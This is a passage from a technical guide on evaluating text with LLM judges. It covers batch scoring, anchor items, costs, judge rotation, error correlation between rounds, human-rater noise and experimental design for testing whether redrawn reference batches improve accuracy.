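Two common items are rarely enough for precise correction. If a user estimates a batch's offset from two scores, the estimate has half the noise variance of a single score, and subtracting it adds that noise to every other score in the batch. The correction helps only when the variance of the offsets is larger than this added variance. When the user redraws all the batches, every item helps to link them, so common items add little. They are most useful when there is only one round or when the user scores different items on different days.

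Common items should cover the range of quality, because a summary that gets a 5 in every batch can't show that the judge scored one batch more generously than the rest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of anchor affected reliability about as much as the choice of judge, and common items should be chosen with similar care.

### Choosing the batch size and number of rounds

If an item takes *L* tokens and the instructions take *I*, scoring *n* items in batches of *k* for *N* rounds requires about

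*N* × *n* × (*L* + *I*/*k*)

tokens of input. Larger batches reduce only the second term, as *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* also found when it measured the cost of shared instructions. Suppose an article and its summary take 500 tokens and the instructions take 300. One round then costs 80,000 tokens with one summary per prompt, 53,000 in batches of ten and 51,500 in batches of 20. Going beyond ten saves almost nothing.

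Batching saves more when items are short. If a tweet takes 50 tokens and the instructions take 300, batches of 25 reduce the cost by 82%. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight models classify 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. Six models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy when the batch size rose from 1 to 100. Two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches. When the task was to identify a tweet's topic, several models became more accurate as batches grew, possibly because the other tweets showed them how the categories differed. Sorting tweets into categories is easier than scoring long summaries for coherence, so these results are not a reliable guide to batch sizes for the running example.

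For long items, the number of rounds therefore determines most of the cost, and the user can choose the batch size based on accuracy. Two rounds are usually enough to connect the batches. The benefit of more rounds depends on how correlated their errors are. At the correlation of 0.47 given earlier for redrawn companions, the average of two rounds has 74% of a single round's error variance, five rounds have 58% and ten have 52%. Going from five rounds to ten doubles the cost but removes only about a tenth of the remaining variance.

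### Items that arrive one at a time

If a new summary arrives after the original 100 have been scored, the user can keep those 100 as a bank and draw nine companions from it for each round. The offset is the average difference between the companions' scores in the new prompt and their stored scores. If they score 0.4 points higher on average, the user subtracts 0.4 from the new summary's score.

With nine companions, estimating the offset adds about 11% to the noise variance of each new score. The larger drawback is token use. With the token counts above, five rounds take 26,500 tokens for one new summary, ten times as many as each summary took in the original scheme. If the user can wait for several summaries to arrive, each batch can contain more new summaries and fewer from the bank. Niu and Rosenberger's method for an unknown number of judges gives a minimum number of bank summaries for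 such batches. Until every poster has been reviewed, their method assigns each new judge at least one poster that already has a review, so the design stays connected whenever the judging stops.

Bagdon and colleagues trained a small language model on the best-worst scores so that it could score each new tweet without comparing it to others. The model's scores for new tweets correlated with human scores at 0.75 when its training scores came from the largest number of sets, compared with 0.78 when the same model was trained on human scores.

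A bank is valid only while the judge stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of model versions on student essays and found that every version change shifted the average score, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays. Users should therefore rescore part of the bank regularly and adjust the scale before mixing scores from different versions.

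Human scores for the fixed essays also let the user correct for the judge's overall strictness. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 such essays were enough to remove most of the error that this correction can remove. In the worst case, the correction reduced the share of essays that wrongly fell below a pass mark from 56% to 10%. The judge's scores for particular essays still differed from human scores after the correction.

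### Rotating judges over items

Equal replication can also balance the strictness of different judges. In *CyclicJudge*, a model answers many benchmark questions and a panel of judges marks the answers. The method assigns the judges in turn, so that each marks the same number of answers, rather than having every judge mark every answer. The judges' individual strictness then cancels out of the average.

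Let σγ² be the variance of the judges' average offsets, σβ² the variation between a model's answers to the same question, and σε² the remaining noise. With *n* questions and *B* answers to each, each marked once, these sources contribute the following variance to the benchmark score:

Judge chosen at random for each answer = (σβ² + σγ² + σε²) / *nB*

Judges in rotation = (σβ² + σε²) / *nB*

Rotation removes σγ² without any extra calls. In a test with five judges and five calls per question on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks, a single judge disagreed with the full panel on the best model in 51.3% of trials. Random assignment reduced this to 32.8% and rotation to 20.0%. Having all five judges mark one answer per question gave 27.2%, higher than with rotation because the same number of calls covered fewer answers. On a second benchmark about mental health support, all three ways of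 mixing judges always agreed with the panel on the best model.

A user with five judges and five rounds can apply the same idea to the 100 summaries by giving each judge one complete round. Every summary then gets one score from each judge, and a judge that is half a point too strict lowers all 100 averages by a tenth of a point. If different judges scored different batches in the same round, some summaries could get the strict judge more often than others, which would unfairly lower their plain means.

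## Testing whether varied references helped

If redrawn batches give better scores than criterion-only prompts, the judge's errors may have become less alike from round to round. The improvement could also come from showing the judge any companions at all, changing the order, having a better mix of quality in each batch, or spending more on calls. To separate these explanations, a test has to change one thing at a time.

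### Five conditions

With the 100 summaries, the user runs several rounds under each of these conditions:

| Condition | What the judge sees | What differs from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-only | One summary per prompt, same prompts every round | |
| Fixed | Random batches of ten, same prompts every round | The judge has companions |
| Shuffled | The same batches, in a new order every round | The order changes |
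| Redrawn | New random batches, in random order | The companions change |
| Rule-based | New batches that each mix strong and weak summaries, in random order | The mix of quality is deliberate |

The judge, temperature, instructions and score format should be the same in every condition. The criterion-only prompt should be the batch prompt with only one summary in it, including any permission to use decimals or instruction to write an analysis first. The difference between the criterion-only and fixed conditions will still combine the help from companion summaries with the difficulty of a longer prompt.

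The fixed batches have to be random, so that redrawing them changes which items are judged together without changing the typical mix of quality. A single random division can give unusually good or bad results by chance, so it makes sense to repeat the fixed and shuffled conditions from several divisions.

When batches are random and in random order, a single round is the same experiment in the fixed, shuffled and redrawn conditions, so all three can share their first-round calls. Their single-round scores must therefore be equally accurate on average, and any difference between their five-round averages comes from how the rounds combine.

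Matching conditions on cost is harder than matching them on the number of rounds. At the token counts used earlier, five rounds in batches of ten take 265,000 input tokens, enough for only 3.3 criterion-only rounds. But some providers charge for a prompt once and let the user draw many responses from it, so repeating a prompt is much cheaper than sending a new one. The simplest solution is to collect extra rounds in the cheaper conditions, then compare the results at equal rounds to help explain the gain and at equal cost to see whether it was worth the money.

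The two main published experiments each ran only some of the conditions:

| Condition | Yuan and colleagues | Korikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-only | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed | Preliminary runs, no figures | Yes, but batches followed the search ranking |
| Shuffled | No | Yes, but batches followed the search ranking |
| Redrawn | Yes | Yes |
| Rule-based | Yes | No |

Neither experiment had random fixed batches with published results, measured the error correlation, or compared batches with criterion-only prompts at equal cost.

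### Measuring errors instead of scores

The error of item *i* in round *t* is its score minus its human score, *e*ᵢₜ = *s*ᵢₜ − *y*ᵢ. From these errors and the scores, the user calculates five things for each condition:

- **Single-round error** is the average of *e*ᵢₜ² over all items and rounds.
- **Variance between rounds** is the average squared distance of an item's scores from their own mean.
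- **Error correlation, ρ,** is the Pearson correlation across items between the errors of two rounds, averaged over all pairs of rounds. Five rounds make ten pairs.
- **Error of the average** is the average squared error after combining two, three, four and five rounds.
- **Agreement with people** is the Pearson or Spearman correlation between the averaged scores and the human scores.

Here are two rounds for four summaries under two of the conditions:

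| Summary | Human score | Fixed, round 1 | Fixed, round 2 | Redrawn, round 1 | Redrawn, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Every score is off by half a point, so the single-round error is 0.25 in both conditions. The two fixed rounds have identical errors (+0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5), so ρ is 1 and averaging does not reduce the error. In the second redrawn round, the errors for C and D change sign. The products of the paired errors now sum to zero, so ρ is 0. The errors for C and D cancel when averaged, and the error of the average falls to 0.125.

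The scores themselves still correlate at 0.82 between the two redrawn rounds, mostly because A and B really are worse than C and D, which a good judge should find every time. Someone who relied on this correlation would wrongly conclude that the second round added little. A user could also lower it just by making the judge less accurate.

Other measures of variety can mislead too. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) constructs two panels of four judges, all equally accurate. One panel scores 14% higher on a standard measure of how many different directions the errors take, yet the squared error of its average is 25% higher. The measure squares each correlation between judges' errors, so errors that cancel count the same as errors that add up.

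For pass-or-fail verdicts, the user can code each error as 1 and each correct verdict as 0, then correlate these values, as Kohli did. Kim and colleagues instead counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that agreeing on correct answers didn't make the models look dependent.

An average over all pairs can also hide a pattern. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data with 21 judge configurations and found an average error correlation of 0.36, with 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between families. In the rule-based condition, looking at pairs of rounds separately could reveal a similar pattern. If rounds 2 to 5 correlate more strongly with each other than with round 1, the same companions may be returning.

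Some of ρ may come from how the judge uses the scale. A judge that scores weak summaries too high and strong ones too low makes the same kind of error in every round, but a simple rescaling could correct it. The user can check for this by adapting Kohli's permutation test. Kohli sorted items into three bands by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors within each band. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so the level of human disagreement accounted for little of it. The user would instead band summaries with similar human scores and shuffle each round's errors within those bands. Any correlation left after shuffling comes from errors that depend on the human score.

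### How noisy human scores raise ρ

The user compares every round with the same human scores, so a mistake in those scores counts as an error shared by all rounds and raises the measured ρ.

Write the human score as *y* = *q* + *h*, where *q* is the summary's true quality and *h* is the human error, with variance σh². The measured error is then (*s* − *q*) − *h*. If the human and judge errors are independent, *h* adds σh² to both the covariance between rounds and the variance within each round:

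Measured ρ = (*C* + σh²) / (*V* + σh²)

Here *C* is the true covariance between two rounds' errors and *V* is the true variance of one round's errors. For redrawn companions in the running example, *C* is 0.36, *V* is 0.77 and the true ρ is 0.47. If one rater's error has a variance of 0.30, the measured ρ is 0.53 using the average of three raters and 0.62 using one rater. With one rater, five rounds would seem equivalent to 1.4 independent rounds instead of 1.7.

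Human error adds the same σh² to the squared error of the average in every condition, so subtracting one condition's squared error from another's removes it. It does not cancel from ρ or the effective number of rounds, because both are ratios.

With two independent raters, the user can also correct ρ. To remove the human error from the covariance, the user measures round 1 against the first rater and round 2 against the second. The user also subtracts one rater's error variance from *V*, estimating it as half the variance of the difference between the two raters' scores. This works only if the raters have not seen each other's scores. SummEval's experts did see each other's scores in their second round.

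Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring used two raters in a similar way. Twelve LLM judges seemed to compress the scale on a set of Portuguese essays. On average, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high out of 1,000 and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. But essays that a human rater happens to underrate tend to end up in the lowest fifth, where even a perfect judge would appear too generous. Sunkavalli therefore took four sets of English essays with two raters each, sorted the essays by the first rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the second rater's. The compression remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

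For right-or-wrong labels, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct a judge's estimated error rates when the human annotators' error rates are known. The correction also assumes that, for a given true answer, the judge's mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes. Without the correction, the estimates measure how often the judge agrees with the annotators, who may be wrong.

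None of these corrections can remove an assumption that the raters share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Possible explanations include unwritten rating conventions, overly literal reading, and a reluctance to give top marks, but the data couldn't distinguish between them. When judges agree, the label-checking method in *JABER* (2026) still estimates both the probability that the label is right and the probability that the judges share a bias.

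Sometimes there may be no single correct score, because reasonable people disagree. Li, Yu and Li compared the verdicts of a panel of 32 models with the full spread of human labels on three language tasks, using about 100 human labels per item. The panel matched that spread about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels would have. A user could also express the value of five rounds as an equivalent number of human labels, but would need far more than three human scores per summary.

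### Separating the reference set from the call

In the redrawn condition, each round changes both the companions and the random draw from the model, so one score per round can't show how much each contributed to the variation in scores. To separate the two effects, the user has to run at least some batches more than once without changing anything.

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is the standard way to split score variance by source. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) is a tutorial on using it with LLM judges. In its example, three models score 120 simulated answers by learners of English, using four versions of the prompt and five runs of each combination. The first analysis estimates how much variance comes from the answers, prompts, models, runs and their interactions. The second uses those estimates to predict how reliable other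 designs would be.

For a single model and prompt, the five runs agreed closely, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. But Kishore also counted disagreement between prompts and between models as error, leaving out shifts that affect all answers equally. On this measure, differences between the answers accounted for only 74% of the variance in single scores. Running the same prompt five times raised this share to 78%, while splitting four calls among two prompts and two models raised it to 88%.

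The reference set can take the place of the prompt in this analysis. One reference set is then a complete division of the 100 summaries into ordered batches, and the user runs every prompt in it *n*ₖ times. With *n*ᵣ reference sets, the error variance of an item's average is

σc²/*n*ᵣ + σe²/(*n*ᵣ*n*ₖ)

With a context variance of 0.16 and a call noise variance of 0.25, averaging five calls with one reference set gives a score with variance 0.21, while averaging one call with each of five sets gives 0.082. If every call costs the same, using a new set each time is always better, so repeated calls with the same set are useful for the test but not for everyday scoring. Repeats can be worthwhile in everyday scoring if they are cheaper. When a second response to the same prompt costs 30% as much as the first, making two calls per set gives about 10% less variance for the same money than making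 one.

To estimate the context variance, the user has to average the calls for each set, compute the variance of those averages, and subtract the share due to call noise, estimated from the repeats. Call noise makes the averages differ even if companions have no effect. With two calls per set, the averages have a variance of 0.16 + 0.25/2 = 0.285, of which only 0.16 is context variance.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mistake can reverse conclusions when prompts are reworded. Its first example has two judges that each choose answer A half the time. One chooses at random whatever the wording, while the other always chooses A with half the wordings and always B with the rest. Telling them apart requires repeated calls with the same wording.

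Feng and colleagues had judges compare pairs of answers, using *K* wordings and both orders, with *R* calls for each combination. If *U* is the probability that two identical calls disagree, the simple estimate of how much the wording matters is too high by

(*K* − 1)*U* / (2*KR*)

The simple estimate is too high because it compares each call with itself as well as with the others, and a call always agrees with itself. Counting only agreement between different calls removes the excess. As a check, the researchers gave identical prompts different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per combination, the simple estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005.

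They then lowered the temperature of one judge, Qwen3.6-27B, from 1 to 0, using 48 wordings and four calls:

| Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that identical calls disagree | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Effect of wording, simple estimate | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Effect of wording, corrected | 0.011 | 0.054 |

Repeated calls became almost perfectly consistent, while the effect of the wording grew nearly fivefold. The simple estimate did not show this increase because the fall in call noise hid it. This pattern can occur without any change in the model's preferences. Suppose that at temperature 1, answer A has a 73% chance of being chosen under one wording and a 27% chance under another. At temperature 0.2, the chances become 99.3% and 0.7%, so repeated calls with the same wording almost always agree, but the two wordings almost always give opposite verdicts.

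Companions could have the same effect, although Feng and colleagues didn't test them. The five conditions may show more context error at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, so the test should use the temperature planned for the real scoring. The control with identical prompts is also easy to adapt. The user labels repeats of the fixed condition as if they were different reference sets and checks that the corrected context variance is close to zero. The published theory covers only verdicts, but subtracting the call noise as above serves the same purpose for numerical scores.

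### Reproducible scores that are still wrong

The variance that generalizability theory attributes to the items includes the shared error as well as real differences in quality, since both stay the same in every round. To demonstrate this, Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated judges. The averaged scores correlated with human scores at 0.88 and met the usual standards for agreement. Yet for every standard deviation of extra length, the judges' scores rose by 0.23 points more than the human scores. Neither the reliability analysis nor the agreement measures showed the problem. Kishore found it by plotting the difference between judge and human scores against length, a check that also works for the summaries.

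Sunkavalli's audit found a similar gap between reliability and accuracy with real essays. It covered 2,377 essays and twelve judges, each of which scored every available essay at least three times. On the Portuguese essays, nine judges reached a dependability of 0.80, a common standard, with one call, and the other three needed two. But their correlations with human scores were only between 0.47 and 0.56, and their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Sunkavalli concludes that repeating the calls makes a biased estimate more precise.

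The low correlations may partly reflect unreliable human scores. The English essays allow a fairer comparison because two trained raters scored each one, so Sunkavalli could check whether a judge agreed with the human scores more closely than the raters agreed with each other. With three calls averaged, the best judge met this standard in only one of the four sets. In another, its typical error was 0.85 points, while the two raters typically differed by 0.63.

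A judge can get a perfect reliability figure by repeating its scores, even if they are unrelated to quality. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave exactly the same scores, for a reliability of 1.000. The paper recommends varying the wording of the prompt instead.

### How much data the test needs

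All five conditions should use the same summaries so that the user can compare scores item by item. Some summaries are hard to judge in every condition, so using different summaries for each condition would add differences in difficulty to the result.

With the variances of the running example, the expected squared error after five rounds is 0.57 for fixed batches and 0.44 for redrawn batches. If the errors are normally distributed and the summaries are independent, detecting this difference 80% of the time takes about 250 summaries scored in both conditions, or about 500 in each if the two conditions use different summaries. The 100 summaries in the running example are too few, but SummEval has 1,600.

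The user can compare the fixed, shuffled and redrawn conditions more precisely by including summaries that nobody has rated. A single round has the same expected error in all three conditions, and averaging the rounds reduces that error by the variance between rounds. The expected gain from redrawing is therefore the increase in that variance, from 0.20 to 0.33 in this example, which the user can measure from the judge's scores alone. The user still needs human scores for the criterion-only and rule-based conditions, because single scores may differ in accuracy there.

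The ten scores from one prompt are not independent, because a lenient call can raise them all. When bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, the user should therefore draw whole batches in the fixed and shuffled conditions. In the redrawn condition, batches overlap from round to round, so the user should draw whole rounds. A resample will sometimes include the same round twice. The user needs to leave out such pairs when calculating ρ, because a round's errors always match themselves perfectly. With only five rounds, this gives a rough answer. Rerunning the whole test from several random starting divisions is more reliable.

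These methods show how much the result would vary with new batches and calls for the same summaries. Testing whether it would hold for other summaries requires resampling the summaries. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, the difference between two judges' sensitivity to wording was −0.0125. The 95% interval was −0.0207 to −0.0044 for new calls on the same items, but −0.0256 to 0.0005 when they took the choice of items into account. The second interval includes zero, so the difference might disappear on other items, even though the evidence for it on those items was good.

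The user should also decide how to treat ties before seeing the results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a judge choose among eight computer-made transcriptions of each of 476 financial tables. Many transcriptions tied. The judge's choices were better than random when Kim broke ties in favour of the earliest transcription, but worse than random when Kim favoured the latest.

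Batch size, temperature, wording and the redrawing rule all need to be chosen on summaries that the final test doesn't use. Yuan and colleagues explored their settings on Topical-Chat and FED, so their results on HANNA and QAGS are the cleaner evidence for *BatchEval*. Feng and colleagues repeated their temperature experiment on 320 new items and with 24 new wordings, fixing their plans in advance, and the effect of wording again rose at temperature 0.

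If the judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts and the user wants to report a pass rate, the human-labelled sample adds uncertainty of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the rate with

True rate = (judge's rate + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

where *q*₁ is the share of good items that the judge passes and *q*₀ the share of bad items that it fails. If these are 0.9 and 0.7 and the judge passes half of all items, the corrected rate is 33%. Because *q*₀ and *q*₁ are themselves estimates, even an unlimited number of judged items leaves a wide margin of error when the human sample is small. With those error rates and a judge that passes 30% of items, a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled examples.

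### Reading the results

The pattern of measurements shows where an improvement came from. The first row of this table is the fixed condition from the running example, and each other row changes one thing about it. All figures are for five rounds.

| What happened | Single-round error | Variance between rounds | ρ | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed batches | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
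| Errors became less alike | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Each round became noisier | 1.27 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| The judge compared better | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

When redrawing the references works, the variance rises, ρ falls and single scores stay as accurate as before, so the average improves. Added noise also raises the variance and lowers ρ, and in this example it changes both more than redrawing does. If the variance rises but the error of the average does not fall, the user has only added noise or made single scores worse in some other way.

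If the single-round error falls and ρ stays the same, the judge made better comparisons in every round. The average improves too, but changing the companions between rounds may not have contributed, and fixed batches might work just as well.

Real results will often combine these patterns. The error of the average equals the single-round error minus the variance, so the user can calculate exactly how much a change in each contributed to an improvement. Suppose rule-based batches lower the single-round error from 0.77 to 0.60 and raise the variance from 0.20 to 0.30. The error of the average falls by 0.27. More accurate single scores account for 0.17 of this, and greater variation between rounds accounts for 0.10.

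If the squared error falls but the correlation with human scores doesn't change, the judge has probably become more or less lenient overall. Subtracting a constant from every criterion-only score might have achieved the same result for much less money.
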